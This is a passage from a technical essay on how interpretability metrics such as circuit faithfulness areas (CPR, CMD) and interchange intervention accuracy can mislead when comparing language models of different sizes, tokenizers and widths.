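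Random circuits score close to this. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, which predicts a larger model's circuits from a smaller one's, an untrained random mapping has a CPR of 0.25 on all six tasks in Llama-3 3B and reaches 0.28 in one pair of Qwen-2.5 models. On IOI, the CMD of random circuits in MIB is 0.75 for GPT-2 Small, 0.74 for Llama-3.1, 0.72 for Qwen-2.5 and 0.69 for Gemma-2. A faithfulness of 0.15 at half the edges and 0 at every smaller size would be enough to produce Gemma-2's lower value, so it needn't mean that random circuits recover much of that model's behavior.

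CPR can fall below 0.25, because circuits can do worse than the empty circuit. On addition in GPT-2 Medium, one set of transferred circuits has a CPR of −1.09.

The floor of 0.25 distorts ratios of CPR scores. The transfer study divides the CPR of its predicted circuits by the CPR of circuits found directly in the larger model. On multiple-choice questions, this ratio is 50% for the transfer from Llama-3 1B to 8B and 28% for the transfer from Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B. Subtracting the floor from every score before dividing reduces these to 34% and 6%. Without this correction, a random ranking would get 23% in the Qwen pair. The floor also affects claims that transferred circuits match or beat direct ones. On the subtraction task in Llama-3 3B, the direct circuits from the study's main method have a CPR of 0.25, so transferred circuits could match them without being better than random.

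### Where the weight falls

Researchers usually hope to find circuits with 1–2% of the edges, but the 1% and 2% sizes together receive less than 3% of the weight. The 20% and 50% sizes together receive 60% of it.

If a ranking recovers nothing at small sizes and then everything at 1% of the edges, its CPR is 0.99 and its CMD is 0.007. If full recovery comes at 5% instead, CPR is 0.97 and CMD is 0.034. The second circuit is five times as large, but its CPR is only slightly lower. Published tables round to two decimal places, so full recovery at 1% and at 2% both give a CMD of 0.01.

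Small errors in very large circuits can outweigh this difference. A ranking whose circuits match the full model at every size except 20% and 50%, where they are off by 0.05, has a CMD of 0.03, about the same as a ranking whose circuits recover none of the model's performance at sizes below 5%.

On IOI in GPT-2 Small, eight of the ten methods that Arad and colleagues list have a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03. These scores clearly distinguish the methods' circuits from random ones, but are little help in determining which method finds the smallest faithful circuit.

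### One grid, four graphs

The table gives the MIB results that Arad and colleagues report for EAP-IG on IOI. It also gives the number of edges allowed in each model at the smallest of the ten circuit sizes, assuming that every head has separate keys and values.

| Model | Edges at 0.1% | Random CMD | EAP-IG CMD | EAP-IG CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 74 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 3.20 |
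| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 180 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,593 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 2.08 |

Llama-3.1 has the best CMD, and the grid alone could explain its lead over GPT-2 Small. Suppose IOI needs 1,000 edges in both models, a circuit recovers no performance until it includes all of them, and the method ranks them first. In GPT-2 Small, 1,000 edges are 3.1% of the graph, so recovery first appears at the 5% point and CMD is 0.03. In Llama-3.1, the smallest circuit on the grid already includes all 1,000, so CMD is 0.00. The scores would differ by about as much as the real ones, even though both models need the same number of edges.

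This is an inference from the grid, not a finding of the benchmark, and graph size can't explain all the differences in CMD. Gemma-2's graph is more than twice the size of GPT-2 Small's, but its CMD is slightly worse. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1 has a CMD of 0.14 and Gemma-2 has 0.06, although Llama's graph is 21 times as large. A method can also work better in one model than in another. Isolating path effects, a method that scores whole paths from input to output, has a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG has 0.02.

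Gemma-2 is the worst of the four on CMD but far ahead on CPR. Its CPR of 3.20 means that, on average, its circuits below full size prefer the right answer almost four times as strongly as the full model does. The average uses the grid's weights, and preference is measured relative to the empty circuit. Gemma-2 could have strong components that reduce its preference for the right answer, or the gap between the full model and the empty circuit could be small, and the area alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

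### Two versions of GPT-2 Small

Summaries of a faithfulness curve can disagree even for two models with the same graph. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* gives an example, comparing a standard model with an adversarially trained (robust) one. Both start from GPT-2 Small and train further on the same billion tokens in the same order. The standard model trains normally, while the robust model's training objective gives equal weight to the loss with and without an attack that shifts the token vectors within a small radius to raise the loss. After training, the attack adds 1.64 to the standard model's loss and 0.36 to the robust model's. The two have similar accuracies on IOI, 99.6% and 99.4%.

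The study ranks the edges with EAP-IG on 200 prompts and tests circuits of 16 sizes, starting from a single edge and roughly doubling each time. These are some of the faithfulness scores:

| Edges | 32 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −1.08 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust | −0.89 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

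The standard model is more faithful from 64 to 512 edges, and the robust model is more faithful from 1,000 on. To reach 70% faithfulness, the standard model needs 512 edges and the robust model needs 1,000. Both need 1,000 to reach 85%. At 90% the standard model needs 4,000 and the robust model 1,000, and at 95% they need 16,000 and 2,000. But the standard model has the larger area under the curve, 0.87 against 0.60, which the study calculates on a logarithmic size axis.

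The paper argues that this is not a contradiction, because the area measures how much of the behaviour partial subgraphs recover, including subgraphs too small to be faithful, while the threshold measures the size of a faithful circuit. On this view, neither subgraph reproduces the behaviour well enough below 85% to count as a circuit, so there are no circuits to compare in size. The paper bases its claim about circuit size only on the thresholds.

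The published scores support this reading of the area. Circuits of up to 1,000 edges add 0.40 to the standard model's area relative to the robust model's, and nearly half of that comes from circuits with 128 edges or fewer, almost all of which do worse than the empty circuit. The area also depends on how circuits are built. Choosing edges so that the circuit stayed connected raised EAP-IG's area on IOI by 0.81, three times the difference between the two models. The negative scores at small sizes probably come in part from ranking edges by absolute value, as the paper notes.

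Thresholds also have weaknesses. The true crossing lies somewhere between two tested sizes, so the eightfold gap at 95% could be anywhere from fourfold to sixteenfold. The robust model's curve also dips, from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000. If the circuit has to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, the robust model needs 8,000 edges and the gap shrinks to twofold. At 90%, the standard model falls just short at 2,000 edges, where it scores 0.89, so an increase of about 0.01 would halve the size of its circuit.

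The direction of the result is better supported than its size. All four robust models that passed the study's checks reach 95% with 2,000 edges. In a second pair, trained on another web-text dataset, the robust model needs 2,000 edges and the standard one needs 8,000. However, the study used one set of prompts for each circuit search and did not measure how much the result varies between repeated training runs of the standard model.

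### Other summaries of the same curves

The study publishes all 16 scores for each model, so anyone can calculate other summaries. The figures below are calculated from those rounded scores, except for the published area and the two thresholds.

| Summary | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Log-axis area from 1 edge, as published | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Average on a log axis from 1 edge | 0.08 | 0.06 |
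| Average on a log axis from 32 edges | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Average on a log axis from 256 edges | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Area on a linear axis, as in CPR | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Area on a linear axis minus a floor of 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Average over the first 1,000 edges, linear axis | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Average over the first 4,000 edges, linear axis | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Edges needed for 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Edges needed for 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

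The published areas are sums over the natural logarithm of circuit size, with a maximum of about 10.4, so they are not on the same scale as CPR scores, although they look similar. On the linear axis that MIB uses, the order reverses and the robust model is slightly ahead.

Subtracting a random baseline removes the floor. Each model should have its own baseline, because random circuits score differently in different models. The study of the two GPT-2 models did not include random circuits, so the table uses the same theoretical floor for both, which can't change their order. Subtraction matters most for weak circuits, as in the transfer from Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B. It does not correct the lack of weight on small circuit sizes.

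It also corrects only the bottom of the scale. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar area score for methods that rate how much each input word matters to a model's output. The score is the average change in output as words are removed one by one, starting with the highest-rated. In one example, two linear models each have four inputs and the ratings are exactly right, yet one model scores 0.75 and the other 0.90, because the second relies mostly on a single input. For two real models on the same dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 and 0.8. Edin and colleagues rescale each model's score between its lowest and highest possible values, which can change which model ranks first.

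Applying the same correction to circuits would require finding the best possible ordering of the edges, but 32,491 edges have far too many orderings to search. Without the correction, the area under the curve depends on both the quality of the ranking and how concentrated the task is in the model. Researchers need to separate the two to compare methods by ranking quality alone or models by concentration alone.

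Plotting circuit size on a logarithmic axis gives small circuits more weight. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) object that CPR and CMD give an increase in circuit size from 1% to 2% no more weight than one from 50% to 51%, where nearly every ranking has already recovered the behaviour. Their circuit recognition score uses the area on a log axis instead. They compare two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one that rises early and one that rises late and overshoots. The late curve scores better on both CPR and CMD, while the early curve scores better on the new metric.

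On MIB's ten sizes, averaging over a log axis lowers the floor from 0.25 to 0.05. A curve that reaches full recovery at 1% of the edges then scores 0.72 instead of 0.99, and one that reaches it at 5% scores 0.50 instead of 0.97. The log axis is clearly better for comparing methods within one model, but it can make comparisons between models with different graphs worse. This is because increasing the score's sensitivity to small circuits also increases its sensitivity to graph size. In the example where both models need 1,000 edges, GPT-2 Small scores 0.97 and Llama-3.1 scores 1.00 on the linear axis, but they score 0.50 and 1.00 on the log axis.

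Which model leads also depends on where a log axis starts. In the table, the standard model leads when the axis starts at 1 or 32 edges, but not at 256. A log axis has no natural starting point, so papers need to state the one they use.

Plotting faithfulness against the number of edges instead of the percentage removes the effect of the grid. If GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1 both need 1,000 edges, they get the same score. However, a model that splits the same work among more heads would still look worse. The researcher also has to choose an upper limit, because one graph has far fewer edges than the other. For the two GPT-2 models, a limit of 1,000 edges favours the standard model and a limit of 4,000 favours the robust one.

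Publishing the whole curve avoids choosing a weighting for the reader, and it takes only about ten numbers per model. *Query Circuits* (2025) partly does this. It clips the distance between faithfulness and 1 at each circuit size, reverses it so that higher is better, and uses the resulting score to track the trade-off between size and faithfulness. Clipping stops one extreme ratio from dominating, but it hides how far a circuit overshoots.

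The full curves also show whether the choice of summary matters. If one model's faithfulness is closer to 1 at every circuit size, that model has the lower CMD however the sizes are weighted. If the curves cross, as they do for the two versions of GPT-2 Small, the weighting can determine which model has the lower CMD. For models with different graphs, a reader has to check for crossings with circuit size measured both as a percentage of edges and as a number of edges, because two curves can cross on one axis and not on the other.

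## Comparing intervention accuracy across widths and depths

Two models' interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) scores may not be directly comparable, even though IIA is the percentage of successful trials in every model and needs no empty circuit. A score of 50% can be good on one set of trials and no better than a useless intervention's score on another. The score also depends on how many places in the model the researcher searched and how freely the alignment map could fit the data.

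### What a useless intervention scores

An intervention that has no effect still counts as a success whenever the algorithm predicts the model's original answer. How often this happens depends on how the researchers paired the prompts. MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, pairs them differently for each variable.

The proposed algorithm for multiple-choice questions finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there, so researchers can search for two variables, the position and the answer letter. The second prompt in each pair moves the right option, replaces the letters at random, or does both, and the published score averages the three cases. If only the letters differ, swapping the position should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect succeeds. Such an intervention therefore succeeds in a third of the trials for the position and none for the answer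 letter.

The table gives the score of a useless intervention for four kinds of variable, calculated from the design of the datasets.

| Variable | Score with no effect |
|---|---|
| Answer letter in multiple-choice questions | 0% |
| Carry digit in two-digit addition | 25% |
| Position of the right option | 33% |
| Country, continent or language of a city | about 50% |

For the carry digit, half the pairs are random sums, which have the same carry about half the time. In the other half, the predicted answer always changes. For the cities, half the prompts ask about the attribute the researcher swaps, and half ask about another attribute, which should stay the same.

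An intervention can also score well by copying too much. One of the benchmark's designed pairs is 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. If the first sum uses the carry from the second, the algorithm predicts 82 instead of 92, but 82 is also the answer to the second sum. Replacing the model's whole state just before it answers with its state from the second sum would therefore count as a success, although this transfers every digit and not just the carry. If all the designed pairs work this way, replacing the whole state scores at least 50% in a model that outputs the sum as one token, as Llama-3.1 does. The best alignment map in Llama-3.1 scores 65%. Mueller and colleagues found that the maps worked on the designed pairs and failed on the random ones, and they think the maps probably found the tens digit of the answer.

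A researcher can rescale IIA so that a useless intervention scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1:

corrected IIA = (IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Correcting for the baseline lowers Llama's accuracy from 65% to 53% if the baseline is 25%, and to 30% if it is 50%. The corrected accuracy therefore depends on which useless intervention is used as the baseline.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test of the carry. In its pairs of four-digit problems, the predicted answer differs from the original in exactly one digit, so an intervention with no effect scores 0. The best subspaces scored 1.6% in a model after supervised fine-tuning and 12.5% after its full post-training. These results can't be compared with Llama's 65% because the two tests measure different things.

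### Trials that the model gets right

Mueller and colleagues discard every trial in which the model answers either prompt incorrectly. Llama-3.1 8B gets 96% of the addition problems right and Gemma-2 2B gets 65%. If errors on the two prompts are independent, about 92% of the pairs remain for Llama and 42% for Gemma.

Filtering can also change the baseline. Suppose a model often fails on sums with a carry, so that only one in five of the sums left after filtering has one. Two random sums then have the same carry 68% of the time instead of 50%. If random and designed pairs remain equally common, a useless intervention scores 34% instead of 25%.

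On the multiple-choice questions, the models differ little on the original prompts but a lot on prompts with random letters. Llama gets 90% of the random-letter prompts right, Gemma 70% and Qwen-2.5 0.5B only 52%. The test set has 50 questions, so at most 45, 35 and 26 correctly answered random-letter trials remain. Each trial accounts for almost four percentage points in Qwen, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

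### The carry digit in two tokenizers

Gemma-2 reaches only 44% on the carry, probably because of tokenization. Mueller and colleagues searched two positions, the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt, which have different roles in Gemma and Llama.

In "17+25=", Llama has one token for "25", so the state at that position can hold both digits from the start. In Gemma, the corresponding token is "5", and the "2" is one position earlier. At the last token of the prompt, Llama has to produce all of "42", while Gemma only has to produce "4" and can produce the "2" in the next step. A successful swap of the carry therefore changes "42" to "32" in Llama and "4" to "3" in Gemma.

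Searching every digit token in Gemma would deal with the first difference but not the second. A better comparison would use two models that split numbers the same way. Qwen-2.5 also splits them into digits, but it gets only 37% of the sums right, so few pairs would pass the filter.

### Best layer and average layer

Mueller and colleagues search every layer, keep the better of the token positions they tried at each one, and report both the average score across layers and the best layer's score. The table gives both scores for the multiple-choice questions, with the best layer's score in brackets. The neuron mask learns which coordinates of the hidden vector to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) first learns a rotation, and the last method swaps the whole vector.

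| Variable and method | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, neuron mask | 46 (94) | 84 (99) | 86 (100) |
| Answer letter, DAS | 86 (95) | 95 (97) | 94 (100) |
| Answer letter, whole vector | 35 (99) | 61 (100) | 77 (100) |
| Position, neuron mask | 60 (99) | 63 (84) | 66 (73) |
| Position, DAS | 78 (100) | 77 (93) | 77 (91) |
| Position, whole vector | 49 (99) | 44 (77) | 46 (68) |

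With the neuron mask, Qwen trails Llama by 40 points on the average score for the answer letter but by only 6 at the best layer. The best-layer scores are of little use for comparing the models, because the state at the last token of the last layer determines the next token. Swapping that whole state must transfer the answer, so any capable model can score close to 100%.

The gap in the averages is more informative, but its meaning depends on the method. With DAS it shrinks to 8 points, so Qwen holds the answer letter in most layers, but probably in directions that don't line up with single neurons. The neuron-mask result alone might suggest that Qwen lacks the answer letter in half of its layers.

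When the neuron mask is used for the position variable, Qwen has the higher accuracy at the best layer, but Llama has the higher average accuracy.

An average over layers also depends on layers that do nothing. Suppose a 12-layer model scores 0% in its first six layers and 100% in its last six, for an average of 50%. Adding 12 layers that output zero doesn't change the model's answers, but it raises the average to 75% if they are added at the end and lowers it to 25% if they are added at the beginning.

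The best layer's score is the maximum of many noisy scores, so it tends to be too high, especially in deeper models. With two token positions per layer, the search compares 48 scores in Qwen and 64 in Llama. If the scores differed only through independent random errors, the maximum would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average in Qwen and 2.3 in Llama. This bias hardly affects comparisons between those two models, but it matters more in comparisons with a six-layer model, where the maximum of 12 scores would be only 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes the bias.

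Matching layers by relative depth, such as layer 12 of 24 with layer 16 of 32, avoids the search but assumes that both models reach the same stage of the task at the same fraction of their depth. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, give a reason to doubt this. They ablated features that a model uses both when it answers directly and when it reasons in writing first, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The effect stayed high across most layers in the Qwen3 models but was concentrated in a few layers in Llama-3.1 8B. The profile across layers also changed with size within a model family. They measured an ablation effect rather than IIA, but comparing IIA at a single matched layer could mislead in the same way. Plotting IIA at every layer against relative depth shows whether the two models' profiles have the same shape.

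### How width changes the search

DAS looks for a subspace with k dimensions inside a hidden vector with d. The number of free parameters in that choice shows how much room the search has. A set of k perpendicular unit vectors in d dimensions has dk − k(k + 1)/2 free parameters. Rotating the vectors within their own subspace leaves the subspace unchanged, which removes another k(k − 1)/2. The result is

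free parameters = k(d − k)

The software can store many more parameters than are needed to specify a subspace. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a 512-dimensional vector, whose full rotation matrix has about 262,000 entries. Choosing a two-dimensional subspace takes only 1,020 free parameters. *RAVEL* (2024), the source of the city task, saves computation by learning only the k directions needed.

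| Model | Width | Free parameters, k = 16 | Free parameters, k = half the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 12,032 | 147,456 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 896 | 14,080 | 200,704 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2,304 | 36,608 | 1,327,104 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,096 | 65,280 | 4,194,304 |

If k is fixed, the search's degrees of freedom grow roughly in proportion to width, by a factor of 5.4 from GPT-2 Small to Llama. If k is a fixed share of the width, they grow with the square of the width, by a factor of 28. Mueller and colleagues use both rules, setting k to 16 for the carry and the position, half the width for the answer letter, and an eighth of the width for the city attributes.

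With a fixed k, a wider model gives the search more free parameters but a worse starting point, so its score is not necessarily higher. In a model of width d, a random k-dimensional subspace captures on average k/d of the squared length of any given direction. For k = 16, that is 2.1% in GPT-2 Small and 0.4% in Llama. When k is half the width, the average is 50% in every model, so an untrained map already transfers a good deal.

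Equalising the free parameters can also bias the comparison. Matching the 12,032 parameters of a 16-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 Small requires k = 3 in Llama. If the variable takes up five dimensions in both models, Llama would look worse only because its subspace is too small to hold the variable.

The most informative approach is to test several values of k in each model. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) did this in GPT-2 Small, for sums of three numbers, and found stable results with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. If IIA levels off like this in both models being compared, the rule for choosing k matters little. But that experiment covered only one model width, so it doesn't show at what k IIA would level off in a wider model.

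Some methods learn k during training. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which gives each rotated dimension an adjustable mask and gradually pushes the masks towards 0 or 1. This avoids repeating the search for every possible k, up to 1,024 times for a 1,024-dimensional vector. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar mask for the same reason. The learned k can differ between models, so it needs reporting alongside the IIA.

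A large learned linear subspace doesn't guarantee high IIA. In the strict carry test, Boundless DAS learned a subspace of 2,137 dimensions after supervised fine-tuning and 2,102 after full post-training, just over half the width in both cases, but IIA was no higher than 12.5%.

Few experiments change only the width. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b would be a good pair for one, since they differ in width but have the same number of layers and heads. Running DAS on both, with the same prompts and several values of k, would help separate the effect of width from those of depth and tokenization. The models might still differ in how well they perform the task.

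### Maps that can do the task themselves

Rotations are a narrow class of maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can take any invertible form. They prove that some map then achieves perfect IIA for any algorithm in any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer.
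- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign one to each variable of the algorithm and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because each input has its own hidden state, which identifies it. From that state, the map can compute the value the algorithm gives the variable, store it in one coordinate, and keep the rest of the information in the others. After a swap, the coordinates may form a combination that no real input produces. The inverse of the map can then send this combination to a hidden state that gives the predicted output, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The network therefore needs only a distinct state for each input and a state that triggers each output, because the map does the remaining computation.

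Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second assumption, if its numbers have unlimited precision. This doesn't mean that a researcher could find the perfect map from limited data, so they tested how close training comes to it with three kinds of map. The identity map uses the neurons as they are, the linear map is the kind DAS learns, and the non-linear map is a RevNet, a neural network that can run backwards and so is always invertible.

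The first experiments used small networks with three hidden layers of 16 units. Each input consists of four vectors, and the correct output is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell substantially at the third layer, which would suggest that this layer no longer encodes the variables. With RevNets, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. Even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task, the most complex RevNets reached over 80% IIA.

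Training didn't always find the map that exists according to the theorem. One of the algorithms copies the first vector into its variable, and its IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. A RevNet could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm with over 99% accuracy, but on the full set of 1.28 million it got no higher than 55%, even on the training data.

The researchers also tested indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the last clause begins with the first name or the second. Only the 160M and 410M models learn the task. With a RevNet at the middle layer, IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The algorithm could also be aligned, though less accurately, with the trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task.

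By this measure, an untrained model represents the variable better than a trained one of the same size. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the small models' hidden states end up pointing in similar directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the RevNet to use. This explanation does not depend on whether the model runs the algorithm.

These experiments also come closest to testing the effect of width. The models are 256 to 1,024 dimensions wide, and the swapped part always had half the dimensions of the hidden vector, but the models also differ in depth and ability. The 31M and 70M models come closest to isolating width because they have the same number of layers, but neither can do the task.

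The researchers had to use higher numerical precision and a higher learning rate to train the maps for the two smallest models. For one untrained model, the map's training loss stayed flat for thousands of steps and then suddenly dropped. If this drop comes at different times for two models, training both maps for the same number of steps could give one model a high IIA and the other a low one. The researchers also found no good alignment with the RevNet in one of five other versions of Pythia-410m, each trained from a different random start, although that version had learned the task. This was probably because they hadn't tuned the map's training.

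### The case for linear maps

One response is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Some of Sutter and colleagues' results support this restriction. As Pythia-410m trained, IIA with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while IIA with an eight-layer RevNet was close to 100% from the start.

Another experiment used networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The task has two logically equivalent solutions, one of the form (A and B) or (B and C), the other of the form B and (A or C). In a network trained on the first solution, the right algorithm got a perfect score at the second layer with linear maps, and the wrong one got about 75%. In a network trained on the second, the wrong algorithm got about 65%. With RevNets, the difference between the two algorithms' scores almost disappeared in the first network and disappeared completely in the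 second.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists also commonly use linear maps to relate brain activity to models. It says there is no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though there are examples in small recurrent networks and possibly in a model trained on the board game Othello. This only partly supports using linear maps, because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which would miss variables stored non-linearly.

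Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only when researchers have reason to expect a linear variable. They found the match between linear IIA and model accuracy suggestive, but could not give a formal argument for it. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may partly learn the task.

The restriction can also affect two models unequally. If one stores a variable linearly and the other stores it on a curved surface, linear IIA will be higher for the first even if both use the variable equally well. Some curved representations fit into a linear subspace with enough dimensions. For example, days of the week arranged in a circle need two dimensions, so a one-dimensional subspace would miss part of the representation.

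### What the non-linear entries gained

The BlackboxNLP 2025 competition, which Arad and colleagues describe, tested more flexible maps on MIB. One team extended DAS with two methods. The orthogonal method passes the rotated features through a tanh function, which squashes each number to between −1 and 1. The non-linear method adds a small MLP, but only during training.

| Task in Llama-3.1 8B, average IIA (best layer) | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
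|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry digit | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | no entry |

The large gains on the city attributes show that plain DAS hadn't reached the highest score possible on the benchmark, but they don't show that Llama stores these attributes non-linearly. The simpler method did as well as the one with the MLP, and the MLP isn't used at test time, so the improvement may come from easier training. Arad and colleagues cite the theorem of Sutter and colleagues and call for more checks that the maps find variables the model actually uses. Testing on an untrained Llama would have been a useful check.

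The orthogonal method showed no gain on the carry digit, where a gain would have been most interesting because Mueller and colleagues had suggested that the variable might be non-linear. This is weak evidence against their suggestion, since a single tanh covers few of the possible non-linear forms.

A better method can also easily be mistaken for a difference between models. With DAS, the average country score is 57% for Gemma-2 and 58% for Llama-3.1. The team submitted city results only for Llama, where the team's methods reach 70%. Comparing each model's best available score would put Llama 13 points ahead, but nearly all of that lead would come from the method.

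### Subspaces that work by another route

Even an intervention on a linear subspace can change the output when the subspace doesn't hold the variable the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, the intervention changes behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature.

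A made-up example shows how this can happen. A hidden vector has two coordinates. The first is −1 or +1 depending on some feature of the input, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 on every input, but later parts would add any other value to the answer's score. The model gets its information about the feature by another route. Swapping either coordinate by itself therefore has no effect.

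DAS can also choose the diagonal direction halfway between the two. If the feature is −1 in one input and +1 in the other, swapping along the diagonal moves the vector from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer changes because the second coordinate is now 1. The diagonal therefore gets a high IIA, even though the model never uses it on ordinary inputs.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that such cases may be artefacts of how researchers evaluate subspaces, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. The dispute is largely about what IIA is supposed to establish. The diagonal is a cause if a cause is anything that changes the output when a researcher intervenes on it, but not if a cause must also carry the information when nobody intervenes. Comparing how two models work requires the stricter definition, because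 the diagonal describes something the model could do rather than something it does.

Swapping the whole vector exposes the problem in this example. It moves the state to (+1, 0), which leaves the answer unchanged, so swapping the subspace has a larger effect than swapping the vector that contains it. This check requires two inputs that differ only in the variable. Otherwise, swapping the whole vector also transfers other information and can fail for legitimate reasons.

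A wider vector probably contains more unused and constant directions that a search could combine in this way. If so, illusory subspaces would raise IIA more in wider models, but this is a conjecture.

### Baselines for the map

Repeating the search in an untrained copy of each model is the simplest way to find out how much of a score comes from the map. This baseline is better for rejecting a method than for correcting its scores. With RevNets, subtracting the untrained score would make the two smallest Pythia models' scores negative. If a map does well in an untrained model, the researcher should use a more restricted map. The baseline also needs its own set of trials, because an untrained model gets almost nothing right and the usual filter would discard nearly every pair.

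Control tasks keep the trained model but change what the map has to learn. The idea comes from work on probes, classifiers that predict a variable from a hidden state. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on arbitrary labels, which a model would not be expected to represent, and measuring how well it does. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied this to causal abstraction in the CausalGym benchmark (2024).

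To compare models, the researcher would use the same k and the same training data for the real task and the control. Suppose the real scores are 80% in a narrow model and 85% in a wide one, and the control scores are 40% and 60%. Subtracting the control scores turns the wide model's 5-point lead into a 15-point deficit. But the control has to be about as hard to learn as the real task. Arbitrary labels for hundreds of names require memorisation, while the order of two names follows a simple rule, so a map could fail the control and still be flexible enough to create the variable.

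Dividing IIA by the score for swapping the whole vector, to allow for differences between models, makes some sense for the answer letter, where the whole vector is close to a ceiling. It is misleading for the position variable, where DAS beats the whole vector by 23 points at Llama's best layer and by only 1 point at Qwen's. The ratios are 1.34 and 1.01, so Llama would rank higher even though its IIA is 91% and Qwen's is 100%.

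Testing on new kinds of input is the most convincing check, because it showed that a RevNet map could depend on familiar names. In their main experiment, Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could occur in both, so the test did not reveal this dependence. When they used separate sets of names, they could no longer align the untrained Pythia-410m with the algorithm. The trained model still reached 100% with a RevNet and did reasonably well with a linear map.

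Researchers can also compare rival algorithms within each model. Geiger and colleagues point out that ranking algorithms by IIA shows which one describes a model better, even when none reaches 100%. If the same algorithm scores clearly higher than its rivals in two models, with the same kind of map and on new inputs, that is better evidence of a shared mechanism than two similar scores for a single algorithm. The margin still depends on the map. In the networks with a known algorithm, the correct one led by about 25 and 35 points with linear maps and by almost nothing with RevNets.

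## Comparing models that do not share components

Researchers can calculate faithfulness or IIA for two models without knowing which of their components correspond. Finding out whether the models do a task in the same way is harder, because a head in one model has no designated counterpart in the other, and some newer models have no attention heads at all. Researchers address this by comparing components' roles, intervening at places the task defines, or training a map from one model's components to the other's.

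### Roles across the Pythia family

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the same roles in Pythia models of different sizes. They described the indirect object task as three steps:

- Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that one of the names has already occurred.
- S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from the repeated name (the S stands for subject).
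- Name-mover heads copy the other name to the output, and copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

They measured each step by path patching, which changes the output of one head and lets the change act only through chosen receivers. They then added up the absolute effects of the heads they had classified and divided by the total for all heads that could act on the same receivers. For example, if the S-inhibition heads' absolute effects on the name-movers add up to 1.2 and those of all earlier heads add up to 2.0, the ratio is 60%.

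In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the output. The ratios for the other steps were generally above 50%. These ratios stayed stable from the circuit's formation to the end of training, even though individual heads changed functions. One head in Pythia-160m started acting as a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped after 30 billion. The circuits differed somewhat between model sizes, since Pythia-160m's lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models.

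Like faithfulness, this ratio doesn't depend on the overall scale of a model's logits. But it covers only the heads the researchers could classify, so two models could both score 55% on a step and do the other 45% in unrelated ways.

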